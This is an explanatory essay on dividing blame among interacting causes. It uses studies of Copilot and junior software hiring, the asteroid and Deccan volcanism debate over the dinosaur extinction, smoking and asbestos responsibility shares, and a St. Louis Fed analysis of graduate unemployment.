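Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found something similar in the way large firms buy software. They studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms that employ about 38% of US programmers. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) All the firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code. In a large firm, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it. Those staff already take part in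 regular contract reviews with GitHub, so a review is the easiest time to add Copilot.

GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023, and Raymond and Dillon used the review dates on record in December 2022. A firm due for review in February 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm due in October, and this timing had nothing to do with its hiring plans. In each month, Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their review with firms that had not. Both groups faced the same rise in interest rates and the same technology slump, so their effects should largely cancel out.

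The review dates were not quite random. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews because GitHub's sales staff had originally pursued the biggest customers early in the year. This seems to matter little, since the results barely changed when the researchers allowed large and small firms to follow different trends.

A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the number of workers leaving, and could rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Total technical employment showed no clear change either, but the average firm made only about 16 fewer hires over the year, about 2% of its technical workforce, and the study could not reliably detect a difference that small. As in the payroll study, firms adjusted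 by hiring less rather than by losing staff.

The fall was concentrated among junior workers in jobs that consist mostly of writing code. The researchers used old job descriptions to score how much coding each role involved. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.8% larger fall in junior hiring, but no clear difference among experienced workers. This is some of their strongest evidence, because a general hiring freeze would not be expected to affect mainly junior coders.

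Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found a similar pattern in job advertisements. In the year after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by about 15% relative to those for senior ones, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. But they couldn't see which firms used AI, and the technology slump came at the same time. The contract reviews are much better at separating the effects of AI from those of the slump.

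### From a 7.6% fall to a 29% fall

The 7.6% is an average over all the firms that had a review, and the review made no difference to most of them. Some had already bought Copilot, and others didn't want it. In every 100 firms, only about 20 had Copilot after a year *because* their review had come round. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those 20 firms must account for the whole fall:

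effect of adopting Copilot = effect of the review ÷ rise in adoption

Dividing 7.6% by 0.20 gives 38%, but the published estimate is 29%. Part of the difference is because Raymond and Dillon measure changes as the natural logarithm of the ratio of new hiring to old hiring, and convert to a percentage only after dividing. A fall of 7.6% is −0.079 in logs. Dividing by the exact rise in adoption, 0.193, gives −0.41, which is a fall of 34%.

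The rest of the difference arises because the 7.6% comes from monthly data and the 29% from quarterly data, and the two datasets give slightly different figures for both the effect of the review and the rise in adoption.

| Workers and data | Effect of the review (log) | Rise in adoption | Effect of adopting (log) | Fall in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical, monthly | −0.079 | 0.193 | −0.41 | 34% |
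| All technical, quarterly | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.34 | 29% |
| Junior software engineers, quarterly | −0.108 | 0.211 | −0.51 | 40% |

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% range for the 29% estimate runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, and the range for junior software engineers runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%, so both are compatible with no effect. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because the monthly fall of 7.6% and the effect of the review on hiring of junior software engineers are both statistically significant.

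The calculation fails if reviews affect hiring in some other way, for instance because they happen when firms set their budgets. Raymond and Dillon checked this by moving each review date back a year, to before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. This is limited evidence, because the check covers only the two quarters after each shifted date, whereas the fall after the real reviews became clear towards the end of the first year. Stronger evidence comes from accountants, whose hiring did not fall after the real reviews. It probably would have if reviews came with general budget cuts.

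The 29% figure also applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier. The most eager firms, which bought it straight away, may have used it differently.

### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these firms had been falling since March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot existed. Between 2022 and 2024 it dropped 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 workers per firm each quarter. The estimated effect of adopting Copilot is also 29%, but only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of the drop Copilot could explain under different assumptions.

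| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm is affected as much as the average reviewed firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that adopted because of a review are affected | 3 | 19% |
| All firms with Copilot are affected as much as those | 8.1 | 51% |

On any of these assumptions, about half or more of the drop has another explanation. Raymond and Dillon attribute that part to the wider contraction in technical hiring, but they can't divide it among interest rates, earlier overhiring and the tax change. That part could also include effects of AI that did not come through Copilot. The 51% is not a firm upper limit, because firms that adopted without waiting for a review could have cut hiring by more.

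### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked a similar question in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Workers who used AI chatbots fared no differently from similar workers who didn't, and the data rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours.

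Young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that they lost no more at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at others. If firms were replacing their own beginners with AI, the losses should have been larger at the workplaces that encourage it.

It might have been a small one, though, because chatbot use differed less between the workplaces than their policies suggest. Daily use was 7% where employers did not promote chatbots and 18% where they only encouraged them. If daily use is what reduces hiring, comparing workplaces that differ by 11 percentage points would show only about a ninth of its full effect, for the same reason that the contract reviews showed about a fifth of Copilot's. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect where employers added training and a company chatbot, though only 28% of workers used chatbots daily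 even there. Their records end in 2024, when the decline within US firms was only just becoming clear.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, with employment data from Revelio Labs for 21,559 US firms. At the third of AI adopters that spent most on AI per employee, total employment was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption than at comparable firms that had yet to adopt, and entry-level employment was 12% higher. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change.

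Humlum cites this result as evidence that AI isn't replacing beginners. He says in Gaines (2026), *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, that the firms that spend heavily on AI "are hiring more than anyone else". That is true of the firms in the study, but it doesn't show how much they would have hired without AI.

### Growing firms adopt first

Suppose one firm is set to increase its staff by 9% and another by 2%. The first buys AI, needs fewer new staff, and grows by only 6%. Its staff still grows by four points more than the other firm's, so a simple comparison would suggest that AI created jobs when it actually reduced hiring. This error is due to selection, because the firms that adopt AI differ from the others in ways that also affect their hiring.

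The Ramp data contain good evidence of selection. In the year before adopting AI, the typical heavy spender had grown by 8.9%, against 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar rate, which is much fairer. But each firm still chose when to adopt, and a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire staff in the same month without either causing the other.

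Their checks suggest that the problem remains for heavy spenders. In three of the 11 months they tested before adoption, these firms' employment differed significantly from the path of the later adopters. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about one such month in 20.

In Raymond and Dillon's data, firms that eventually bought Copilot had been growing about twice as fast as the rest before it was launched. After November 2022, technical hiring fell by about 10% at the adopters relative to the others, while technical employment rose by about 7%. The adopters had recruited heavily in 2021 and kept those workers, so their workforces stayed large as their hiring slowed. A simple comparison of the same firms over the same dates could therefore have misled someone into arguing either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

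Selection can therefore explain at least part of the difference between the studies. Copilot could have reduced junior hiring at firms that were still expanding overall. But the results may also differ because of firm size. The average heavy spender in the Ramp data had only 27 employees, about ten of them at entry level, so a 12% rise is roughly one extra beginner. The firms in the Copilot study averaged more than 8,000 employees. Small firms may respond to cheaper software development by taking on more work, and large firms by doing the same work with fewer juniors.

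The Copilot study deals with selection best, because the firms didn't choose when their reviews took place. I give it the most weight on whether AI reduces junior hiring at large firms, but it covers one kind of work and its estimates are imprecise.

### Why the effects on firms don't add up

None of these studies measures how many jobs AI has removed from the whole economy. A junior programmer whom a large firm doesn't hire may find work at a smaller one, so job losses at large firms could overstate the national loss.

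Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also hide job losses. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 workers, while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter now has 25 more workers than its rival, but total employment at the two firms has fallen from 200 to 195. Adding up the jobs gained at firms that use AI would miss the losses at their competitors.

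A comparison between firms also misses anything that affects them all equally. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers lost ground whether or not their employers encouraged chatbot use. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI was responsible. But if both kinds of employers hired less because they expected AI to improve, the result would have been the same.

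## Dividing the harm among causes that interact

Suppose the gardener finds both of the villages she was looking for. In one, frost alone killed 10 of every 100 tomato plants, and in the other, weedkiller alone killed 5. Her own garden had both and lost 50 of every 100. Acting separately, the two causes would have killed about 15 of those plants, so the other 35 died only because the frost and the weedkiller came together. She can't work out from either village how to divide those 35 between frost and weedkiller.

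The problem changes if one cause brought on the other. If she sprayed that evening to finish before a coming frost, then without the frost she would not have sprayed, so some of the weedkiller's harm would also be due to the frost. Researchers have proposed links like this in both the extinction case and the jobs case.

### Whether the asteroid sped up the eruptions

The asteroid can't have started the Deccan eruptions, which were already under way. But Richards, Alvarez and colleagues (2015), in *Triggering of the largest Deccan eruptions by the Chicxulub impact*, proposed that it made them much larger. (Walter Alvarez, who helped to find the iridium in the boundary clay, is one of the team.)

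They first estimated the odds of a coincidence. The main phase of a flood basalt lasts 2–3 million years, and a new flood basalt starts every 20–30 million years, so a large asteroid has about a one-in-ten chance of landing during a main phase. But the largest Deccan lava formations, from the Poladpur upwards, seemed to have begun erupting within about 100,000 years of the impact, and the team put the odds of that happening by chance at about one in 100.

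Those odds make a link worth investigating, but they do little to establish one. They depend on a close match between dates that geologists still dispute. They also assume that geologists picked the impact at random, but geologists study it because of the mass extinction. If an extinction that severe needs both an impact and a burst of eruptions, the impact that geologists study most will be one that coincided with a burst, even if impacts never affect volcanoes.

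The proposed mechanism is shaking. About 0.4% of explosive eruptions happen within a few days of a distant earthquake, roughly ten times as many as chance would produce. Nobody knows exactly why, but seismic waves may unblock the paths through which magma rises. Richards and colleagues think this happened in the partly melted rock under India, about 13,000 kilometres from the crater. They use a rule that relates an earthquake's magnitude M to the energy that reaches a place H kilometres away:

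log₁₀ H = 0.48M − 0.33 log₁₀ E − 1.4

E is the seismic energy in joules per cubic metre of rock. Volcanoes seem to need between about 0.1 and 1 joule per cubic metre to erupt. If the impact was equivalent to a magnitude 11 earthquake, the rule gives about 0.2 under India, which might be enough. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time*, a catalogue of known impacts, puts the magnitude at roughly 10.5, which gives only about 0.04.

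The team's own estimate of 0.1 to 1 joule comes from a simulation of the seismic waves. The simulation assumes that one ten-thousandth of the impact's energy went into shaking. Published estimates of that fraction range from one-hundredth to one hundred-thousandth, so the impact may have shaken India hard enough, but this is far from certain.

The delay is even harder to predict. The team calculated that the deep magma could have taken from 1,000 years to 100 million years to respond, and most likely between 10,000 and 1 million. That range fits almost any surge of lava after the impact, but not one that began earlier.

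The first new dates seemed to support the idea. Renne, Sprain and colleagues (2015), in *State shift in Deccan volcanism at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, found that the eruptions changed character at about the time of the impact. Science News' *Giant asteroid may have triggered deadly volcano eruptions* put the gap at less than 50,000 years. After the team published more dates in 2019, Paul Renne called the match "an important validation" of the hypothesis (Howell 2019, *What Really Killed the Dinosaurs?*). But a gap of up to 50,000 years can't validate the hypothesis if the change may have come before the impact. The paper by Sprain and colleagues concludes only that the dates can't rule the hypothesis out.

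Schoene and colleagues, however, found from zircon dates that a pulse of eruptions began tens of thousands of years before the impact. They called the timing "one of the most remarkable coincidences in Earth history", according to Scientific American's *The Real Dino Killer*. When they later compared both teams' dates, neither set showed the eruptions speeding up at the time of the impact.

Baumann, Regelous and colleagues (2025), in *Tellurium Anomalies Reveal Peak Eruption Rates of Deccan Volcanism*, measured tellurium, an element that volcanoes release, in sediments from Egypt, Tunisia and Italy. These sediments also contain the K–Pg boundary, so the researchers did not have to compare dates from different rocks. They conclude that the strongest pulse of eruptions began before the boundary, which they say may contradict the idea that the impact increased the eruption rate. This is useful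 evidence about the order of events, but tellurium still needs testing at more sites, because mercury also looked like a good marker of eruptions until researchers compared enough records.

The impact probably didn't start the largest pulse, but it could have strengthened a pulse that had already begun. The current dates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

If it did, there would have been less lava without the asteroid, and the asteroid would be responsible for part of the volcanoes' harm. That part is probably small for the extinction itself, because most of the extra lava would have erupted over tens of thousands of years, long after the species that disappeared at the boundary had gone. It could matter more for life's recovery, which Sprain and colleagues note took about a million years, similar to how long the eruptions continued.

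### Whether the eruptions had already weakened life

The eruptions may have increased the number of species the asteroid killed. *Biogenic carbonate mercury and marine temperature records reveal global influence* (Meyer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) describes the impact as the acknowledged main cause and the eruptions as a likely source of extra pressure on living things. The volcanic warming could be severe in places. Petersen and colleagues measured a rise of 7.8 ± 3.3°C in Antarctica at the start of the main eruptions.

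One reply is that the impact was so violent that the earlier state of life made no difference. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* lists a huge tsunami, a worldwide fall of hot debris, widespread fires and an almost immediate winter. In Chiarenza's simulations, the dinosaurs lost nearly all their habitat whether or not the volcanoes had changed the climate first. Losing that habitat would have killed even healthy animals.

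This is a good argument about the dinosaurs, but it is less convincing for groups in which some species survived. Suppose the impact kills 99.9% of every population, and a species needs at least 75 survivors to recover (both figures are invented). A species with 100,000 animals is left with 100 and recovers. If volcanic warming had already halved it to 50,000, the impact leaves only 50 and the species dies out, although it would have survived either cause alone.

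If the impact had killed every animal, or only half of them, the earlier warming would have made no difference. Any weakening from the warming therefore matters only for species that the impact nearly spared. About a quarter of all species survived, so there were probably many that barely survived and many that barely died out.

It is less clear whether the eruptions had weakened many species. The deep sea had cooled again by the time of the impact, and Hull's team found no general rise in marine extinctions beforehand. But populations can shrink a great deal without any species dying out. A better test would compare similar species to see whether those that had become rarer during the volcanic warming were more likely to disappear at the impact layer. The Antarctic study can't provide this test because it records when 24 species disappeared, not how their numbers had changed.

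### How remote work may have led firms to adopt AI

Remote work and AI are rival explanations for the fall in entry-level jobs, but remote work may also have encouraged firms to adopt AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, argues that firms that went remote during the pandemic later found it easier to adopt generative AI because they had already moved their work online and hired people with the technical and managerial skills that AI projects need.

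Some firms simply like new technology and would have adopted both, so comparing remote firms with others would prove little. Schubert looks instead at how much pressure each firm was under to offer remote work. Employees value it, so a firm that hires in a city full of employers who can offer it has to compete. But the pressure has much less effect on a firm whose own work has to happen on site. Schubert therefore combines two scores based on job advertisements from 2019:

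pressure = how well jobs in the firm's cities suit remote work × how well the firm's own jobs suit it

The analysis also controls for each score separately, so that the result doesn't just reflect technology firms or technology cities.

A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 points in the year to September 2024. Comparing occupations within the same firm gave an estimate of 0.7 points. Both effects are large relative to the typical firm's share, which was only about 0.1%.

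The effect was also stronger at firms that ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets this as a sign that these firms had found remote work unproductive and used AI to avoid the problem.

The estimates should be treated with some caution because they are much larger than the simple correlation between remote work and AI adoption. Schubert's explanation is that the firms keenest on remote work tended to be slower to adopt AI. Another possibility is that the measure of pressure reflects something else, such as firms learning about AI from similar firms nearby.

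If the link is real, the harm is harder to divide. Suppose a firm would have hired 100 beginners. Because its staff work remotely, it struggles to train newcomers and hires 6 fewer. Its online systems also make AI easy to adopt, so it uses AI instead of hiring another 4. Without remote work, the firm would have hired all 100, so remote work accounts for all 10 lost jobs. Without AI, it would have hired 94, so AI accounts for 4 of the same 10.

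This also complicates the result from Lambert and Schindler, who found that the effect of AI shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work. They measured AI exposure, not whether a firm had adopted AI. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, then the effect they attribute to remote work could include jobs that AI replaced. Schubert didn't study the hiring of beginners, so nobody yet knows how many jobs that is.

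### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Even when neither cause affects the other, their shares of the harm may not add up to 100%. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show this in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, using a Norwegian study of lung cancer in people who smoked, worked with asbestos, or did both.

| Exposure | Risk of lung cancer | Cases per 10,000 people |
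|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% | 12 |
| Smoking alone | 0.95% | 95 |
| Asbestos alone | 0.67% | 67 |
| Both | 4.51% | 451 |

The attributable fraction is the share of a harm that would disappear if one cause were absent. For people with both exposures, it is:

attributable fraction = (risk with both − risk with the other cause alone) ÷ risk with both

For smoking, this gives (4.51 − 0.67) ÷ 4.51, or 85%. For asbestos, it gives (4.51 − 0.95) ÷ 4.51, or 79%. The two shares add up to 164%.

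The extra 64% comes from counting some cases twice. Of the 451 cases, 12 would have happened anyway. Smoking alone adds 83 and asbestos alone adds 55, for a total of 150. The other 301 occur only when people have both exposures, so removing either one would prevent them. They count once towards smoking's 85% and again towards asbestos's 79%.

Both percentages are correct. If nobody smoked, 85% of these cancers would disappear, and if nobody were exposed to asbestos, 79% would. It is a mistake to treat the two figures as shares of a single total, for example by assuming that smoking's 85% leaves only 15% for asbestos.

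Attributable fractions can also add up to far less than 100%. If someone takes two poisons that are each strong enough to kill, removing only one would not save them. Each poison therefore has an attributable fraction of zero, even though the person would have lived if they had taken neither.

### A formula that adds up to 100%

To divide the harm among causes, Luo and colleagues calculate responsibility shares, which are assigned by a stated rule so that all the shares, including the background's, add up to 100%. They start from the different ways a person with both exposures could have developed cancer.

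| What this person's cancer required | Share of cases | Smoking's portion | Asbestos's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exposures | 67–79% | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking | 6–18% | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos | 0–12% | 0% | 100% |
| Either exposure | 0–12% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither exposure | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can tell which row a given patient belongs in, and the data give only a range for most rows. Averaging the portions still produces an exact answer:

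smoking's share = (both + smoking alone − asbestos alone − neither) ÷ (2 × both)

Each term is a risk from the first table, so smoking's share is (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) ÷ 9.02, or 51.77%. Swapping smoking and asbestos in the formula gives asbestos 45.57%. Background cases, which would have happened anyway, account for 0.12 ÷ 4.51, or 2.66%.

The answer is exact because the uncertainties cancel. Suppose there are ten more people in the "either exposure" row than we thought. To match the observed risks, there must also be ten more in the "both exposures" row and ten fewer in each of the "smoking" and "asbestos" rows. Smoking then loses ten full cases and gains twenty half cases, so its total stays the same.

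The result assumes that the researchers have adjusted for all confounding, that neither exposure protects anyone from cancer, and that neither exposure causes the other. The formula also splits every joint case equally, which is a choice about fairness that medical data can't confirm.

Luo and colleagues show how much that choice matters by applying other rules to the same risks.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
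|---|---|---|---|
| Split joint cases equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| Give more to the person's own vulnerability | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Weight smoking more heavily | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| Weight asbestos more heavily | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

Smoking's share ranges from 33% to 62% depending on the rule, and the last rule makes asbestos the larger cause. The claim that smoking was "52% responsible" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which rule was used.

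Sometimes the data matter more than the choice of rule. In a second example, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4% and keep the other risks the same. Asbestos then gets the largest share under all four rules, even the one designed to count against smoking. The choice of rule matters most when the harm comes mainly from the two causes acting together.

The equal split is also a simple case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among partners. It is the average of what a cause contributes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. Smoking adds 83 cases per 10,000 if it comes first and 384 if it comes after asbestos. The average is 233.5, or 51.77% of 451.

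The Shapley value works for any number of causes, but as causes are added, it soon requires more information than anyone has. Five possible causes of the fall in entry-level jobs can combine in 32 ways, and the calculation requires a figure for how much harm each combination would do.

### Dividing the blame for the end-Cretaceous extinction

The same formula can show what geologists are arguing about. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, so the ones below are invented. Each is the chance that a mass extinction as severe as the real one would have happened at that time. In every scenario the chance is 0.01 with neither cause and 0.95 with both, and only the chances with a single cause differ.

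| Scenario | Impact alone | Volcanism alone | Attributable fractions (impact, volcanism) | Responsibility shares (impact, volcanism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The impact was nearly enough by itself | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95%, 5% | 94%, 5% |
| Neither was usually enough by itself | 0.40 | 0.30 | 68%, 58% | 55%, 44% |
| Either was nearly enough by itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5%, 5% | 49%, 49% |

The first scenario is close to Chiarenza's view of the dinosaurs. The second resembles the "one-two punch" from the Antarctic study. The third would suit someone who trusts both Chiarenza's simulations and the link that Green's team drew between eruption rates and extinctions.

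Supporters of all three could agree about what happened 66 million years ago, when both causes were present. They disagree about what the impact or the eruptions would have done alone, and nobody has observed either case. Better dates for the lava would help only if they changed our view of those two cases.

The third scenario also shows why "the extinction would have happened without the volcanoes" is a weak argument against blaming them. In that scenario, the extinction would have happened without the asteroid too.

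Two of the formula's assumptions may fail in this case. If the impact sped up the eruptions, the causes weren't independent, and "impact alone" would describe a world in which the asteroid hit without affecting the volcanoes. Chiarenza's team also suggests that the eruptions may have protected some species by warming the planet before the impact winter. Suppose this lowered the chance of extinction with both causes to 0.85, while the impact alone still gave 0.90 and volcanism alone 0.05. The formula would then give volcanism a share of about −1%, which can be read as a small benefit but not as a portion of blame.

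Counting species instead of treating the extinction as one event doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the eruptions alone killed the ten Antarctic species that disappeared in the first pulse of extinction. If the impact alone killed the fourteen in the second, volcanism's share is 10 out of 24, or 42%. The fossils would be the same if the impact killed those fourteen only because volcanic warming had already weakened them, but an equal split would then give volcanism half of them and raise its share to 71%.

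### Why "AI caused 85%" is a misreading

Economists have tried to divide the recent trouble in the job market among its causes. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, uses a monthly household survey to relate young people's employment to five factors. Between April 2023 and December 2025, unemployment among recent college graduates rose by 1.98 percentage points. The table shows how large a change each factor predicts.

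| Factor | Predicted change in graduates' unemployment (points) |
|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 |
| More AI-related job openings | +1.68 |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 |
| Fewer manufacturing jobs | −1.60 |
| Total of the five | +2.18 |
| Actual change | +1.98 |

Dividing 1.68 by 1.98 gives AI 85% of the rise, and the same calculation gives job openings 111% and manufacturing −81%. These are percentages of a net change, which is what remains after some factors have offset others, so a headline saying that AI caused 85% of the rise would be misleading.

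If a shop loses 100 customers to a rival and gains 90 from a new housing estate, its net loss is 10 customers, and this method attributes 1,000% of that loss to the rival. AI's share falls to 43% if we instead divide its 1.68 points by 3.89 points, the total for all the factors that pushed unemployment up. Neither percentage is an attributable fraction or a responsibility share, because the study doesn't estimate what unemployment would have been without AI. The St. Louis Fed describes its results as a "relative association".

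The manufacturing figure is a good reason to take that description seriously. If it were causal, the loss of factory jobs would have *reduced* graduates' unemployment by 1.6 points, and it is hard to see how. More likely, manufacturing jobs declined alongside something else that the analysis didn't measure. The same could be true of the AI figure, which is almost the same size.

The choice of outcome also makes a large difference. The share of recent graduates with a job fell by 3.23 points, and AI-related openings predict 0.79 points of that, or 24%. The share who were working or looking for work fell by 1.58 points, but AI-related openings predict a rise of 0.70 points. A writer could therefore use the same table to say that AI explains most of the harm, a quarter of it, or a negative share of it.

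The close match between 2.18 and 1.98 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the five factors together predict other outcomes poorly. They predict a fall of only 1.06 points in the share of graduates with a job, about a third of the actual fall. For Black new entrants with no more than a high school diploma, they predict a rise in unemployment of 4.14 points, again about a third of the actual 12.75. Much of the harm evidently has causes missing from the list.

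The factors may also affect one another. If a firm uses AI for routine work and stops advertising for junior analysts, the lost advertisements count as fewer job openings rather than as AI, so the table could understate the effect of AI. It could also overstate the effect, because states with many AI-related openings may also have many technology firms, which cut back for other reasons.

### Advertisements for AI skills

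The measure of AI is the weakest part of the St. Louis Fed's analysis for judging whether AI is replacing beginners. It counts job advertisements that ask for skills in areas such as generative AI, machine learning and neural networks. The measure therefore rises when a company advertises for ten machine-learning engineers, even though that company is creating jobs, and doesn't change when a company gives its trainees' work to a chatbot without advertising any jobs.

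The St. Louis Fed acknowledges that the advertisements show how the content of jobs is changing, not whether firms are automating them. It suggests that demand for AI skills hurts young people by raising the requirements for a first job. That is plausible, but it is a different harm from replacement. Training could help a graduate meet a new requirement, but it can't help much if the job no longer exists. Yet the article later says that demand for AI jobs "appeared to be displacing some new entrants", which is more than this measure can support.

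Schubert also relies on job advertisements, but they suit that study better because its question is whether firms adopted AI, not whether AI replaced anyone.

The contract reviews in the Copilot study come closer to an attributable fraction, since they allow an estimate of how many more people firms would have hired without one AI tool. On any of Raymond and Dillon's assumptions, about half or more of the drop in technical hiring would have happened anyway. The other causes may have contributed to more than that share, because some firms may have used Copilot to replace junior programmers only when high interest rates were already forcing them to save money. Removing either Copilot or the high interest rates would have prevented those losses.

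## Checking the people and institutions that make the attribution

Suppose the company that makes the gardener's weedkiller sends an expert, who blames the frost for all the dead tomatoes. The expert has an interest in that answer but may still be right, so the gardener should look up the night's temperature before deciding. Blaming one cause rather than another can also benefit a geologist's or economist's reputation or employer.

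### How geologists chose sides

William Glen studied how scientists behaved in the extinction debate while it was going on. In *Science observed*, Glen (1994) concluded that the hypothesis scientists had already chosen predicted how they judged the evidence better than anything else, including their discipline. Both camps commonly relied on outdated data or left out contrary evidence, and members of a research team almost always favoured the same cause.

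Discipline still mattered, especially in narrow specialties.

| Specialists in | Usual view of the impact hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Geochemistry, planets and impacts | Accepted it almost at once |
| Chalky plankton | Mostly accepted that the impact caused the extinction |
| Fossil vertebrates, including dinosaurs | Almost unanimously rejected the impact as the cause |
| Volcanoes | No unusual support for it, but most didn't blame volcanoes either |

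Many palaeontologists judged the whole extinction by the fossils they studied. Plankton specialists could see many species stop abruptly at the boundary, whereas dinosaur fossils were too rare to show an abrupt end. Volcano specialists were an exception, because their training did not lead them to blame volcanoes.

Instruments also influenced what each group found. Berkeley Lab (2010) explains that Frank Asaro and Helen Michel could measure the iridium at Gubbio because they had developed a technique for detecting tiny amounts of an element. Palaeontologists at the time thought that samples a metre apart were close enough for detailed work, according to Keller (2010), in *KT Mass Extinction*. A metre of sediment can take more than 10,000 years to build up, so such samples could not have shown whether species died out within a few years. (This is Gerta Keller, a Princeton palaeontologist and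 the best-known critic of the impact hypothesis, not Brenhin Keller, who worked with Cox.)

People can also adjust a favoured hypothesis to fit awkward evidence. In the mid-1980s some researchers reported that species had died out in several steps around the boundary. Glen found that supporters of the impact hypothesis first dismissed this, then proposed several impacts spread over enough time to explain the steps. That version could at least be tested, but a 2010 review of the evidence found no sign of a second large impact in the last million years of the Cretaceous.

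### What the feud did to the evidence

Bianca Bosker's 2018 Atlantic article, *The Nastiest Feud in Science*, describes a 1988 conference where Gerta Keller presented three years of work on fossil plankton from El Kef, Tunisia. Keller had found that some populations began to decline 300,000 years before the impact. By her account, audience members shouted "Stupid" and "Nonsense" before she got much beyond the introduction. Luis Alvarez had already told The New York Times that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists.

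Some critics of the impact hypothesis gave up. Dewey McLean, an early proponent of the volcanic explanation, accused Alvarez of trying to block his promotion, which Alvarez denied. McLean later blamed the conflict for lasting damage to his health. Chuck Officer announced in 1994 that he was leaving the field. Bosker reports that younger scientists avoided the subject for fear of harming their careers. If so, the small number of papers supporting volcanism in those years is only weak evidence against it, because few people were investigating it.

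Officer also accused the journal *Science* of bias. Over 12 years, it had reportedly published 45 pieces favourable to the impact hypothesis and four on other hypotheses. Its editor denied any favouritism. Judging whether the journal was biased would also require knowing how many papers of each kind it received and how good they were.

The two sides have also fought over rock samples. In 2002 *Nature* reported accusations that Jan Smit, a Dutch geologist who supports the impact hypothesis, had deliberately delayed sharing a core drilled from the Chicxulub crater. Smit called this "ridiculous". Whether or not the accusations were true, nobody can check a result without access to the rock it is based on.

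The conflict also did some good. Opponents of the impact hypothesis searched for weaknesses in standard methods, and Glen credits them with prompting much more precise research. Keller agrees that one lasting benefit was the move from sampling every metre to sampling every centimetre or less.

Keller complains that scientists valued new results for supporting the impact hypothesis, not for putting it to the test. Glen observed this too, but on both sides of the debate. Keller objects to supporters' confidence in the hypothesis, yet calls the evidence against it "irrefutable", which leaves no more room for doubt.

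### The review by 41 authors

As early as 1982, Alvarez said in a lecture that it was no longer debatable that an asteroid had hit the Earth and triggered the extinction of much of the life in the sea. Twelve years later, Glen found that most Earth scientists accepted that at least one impact had occurred, but many, especially palaeontologists, still doubted that it was the main cause of the extinction.

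In March 2010, Schulte, Alegret and colleagues reviewed evidence from around the world in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* and concluded that the impact triggered the extinction. Imperial College London's press release, *Asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, says international scientific panel* (2010), described the 41 authors as a panel of experts. Berkeley Lab, where Luis Alvarez had worked, wrote that the panel had "declared an end" to the controversy and "ruled in favor of the asteroid".

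This makes the authors sound like a court, but according to EARTH Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?*, they came together partly to answer doubters and partly to mark the 30th anniversary of the Alvarez paper. They had wide expertise, but 41 people reviewing the same evidence do not provide 41 independent tests of it.

The review's arguments matter more than the number of its authors, and a dispute over rocks in north-eastern Mexico shows how to weigh them. A thick bed of sandstone there lies above glass spherules from the impact and below the level where the plankton disappear. Keller argues that the sandstone built up slowly, so the asteroid hit about 300,000 years before the extinction, too early to have caused it.

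Schulte and colleagues reply that tsunamis and underwater landslides dumped the sand very quickly. They found no sign that animals settled on the sea floor while the sand built up. The sandstone also contains shells of shallow-water species. If those animals had lived where their shells now lie, the sea level would have had to change by more than 500 metres in an unrealistically short time.

Keller replied to the review two months after it came out, citing old oil wells in the crater where at least 18 metres of Cretaceous limestone lie above the broken rock from the impact. The objection is reasonable, but the impact and later erosion could have disturbed the sediment in the crater. Evidence from elsewhere is harder for Keller to explain. An impact of that size should have left a layer of debris around the world, and Schulte's team found only one such layer across more than 350 boundary sites,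 at the level of the extinction.

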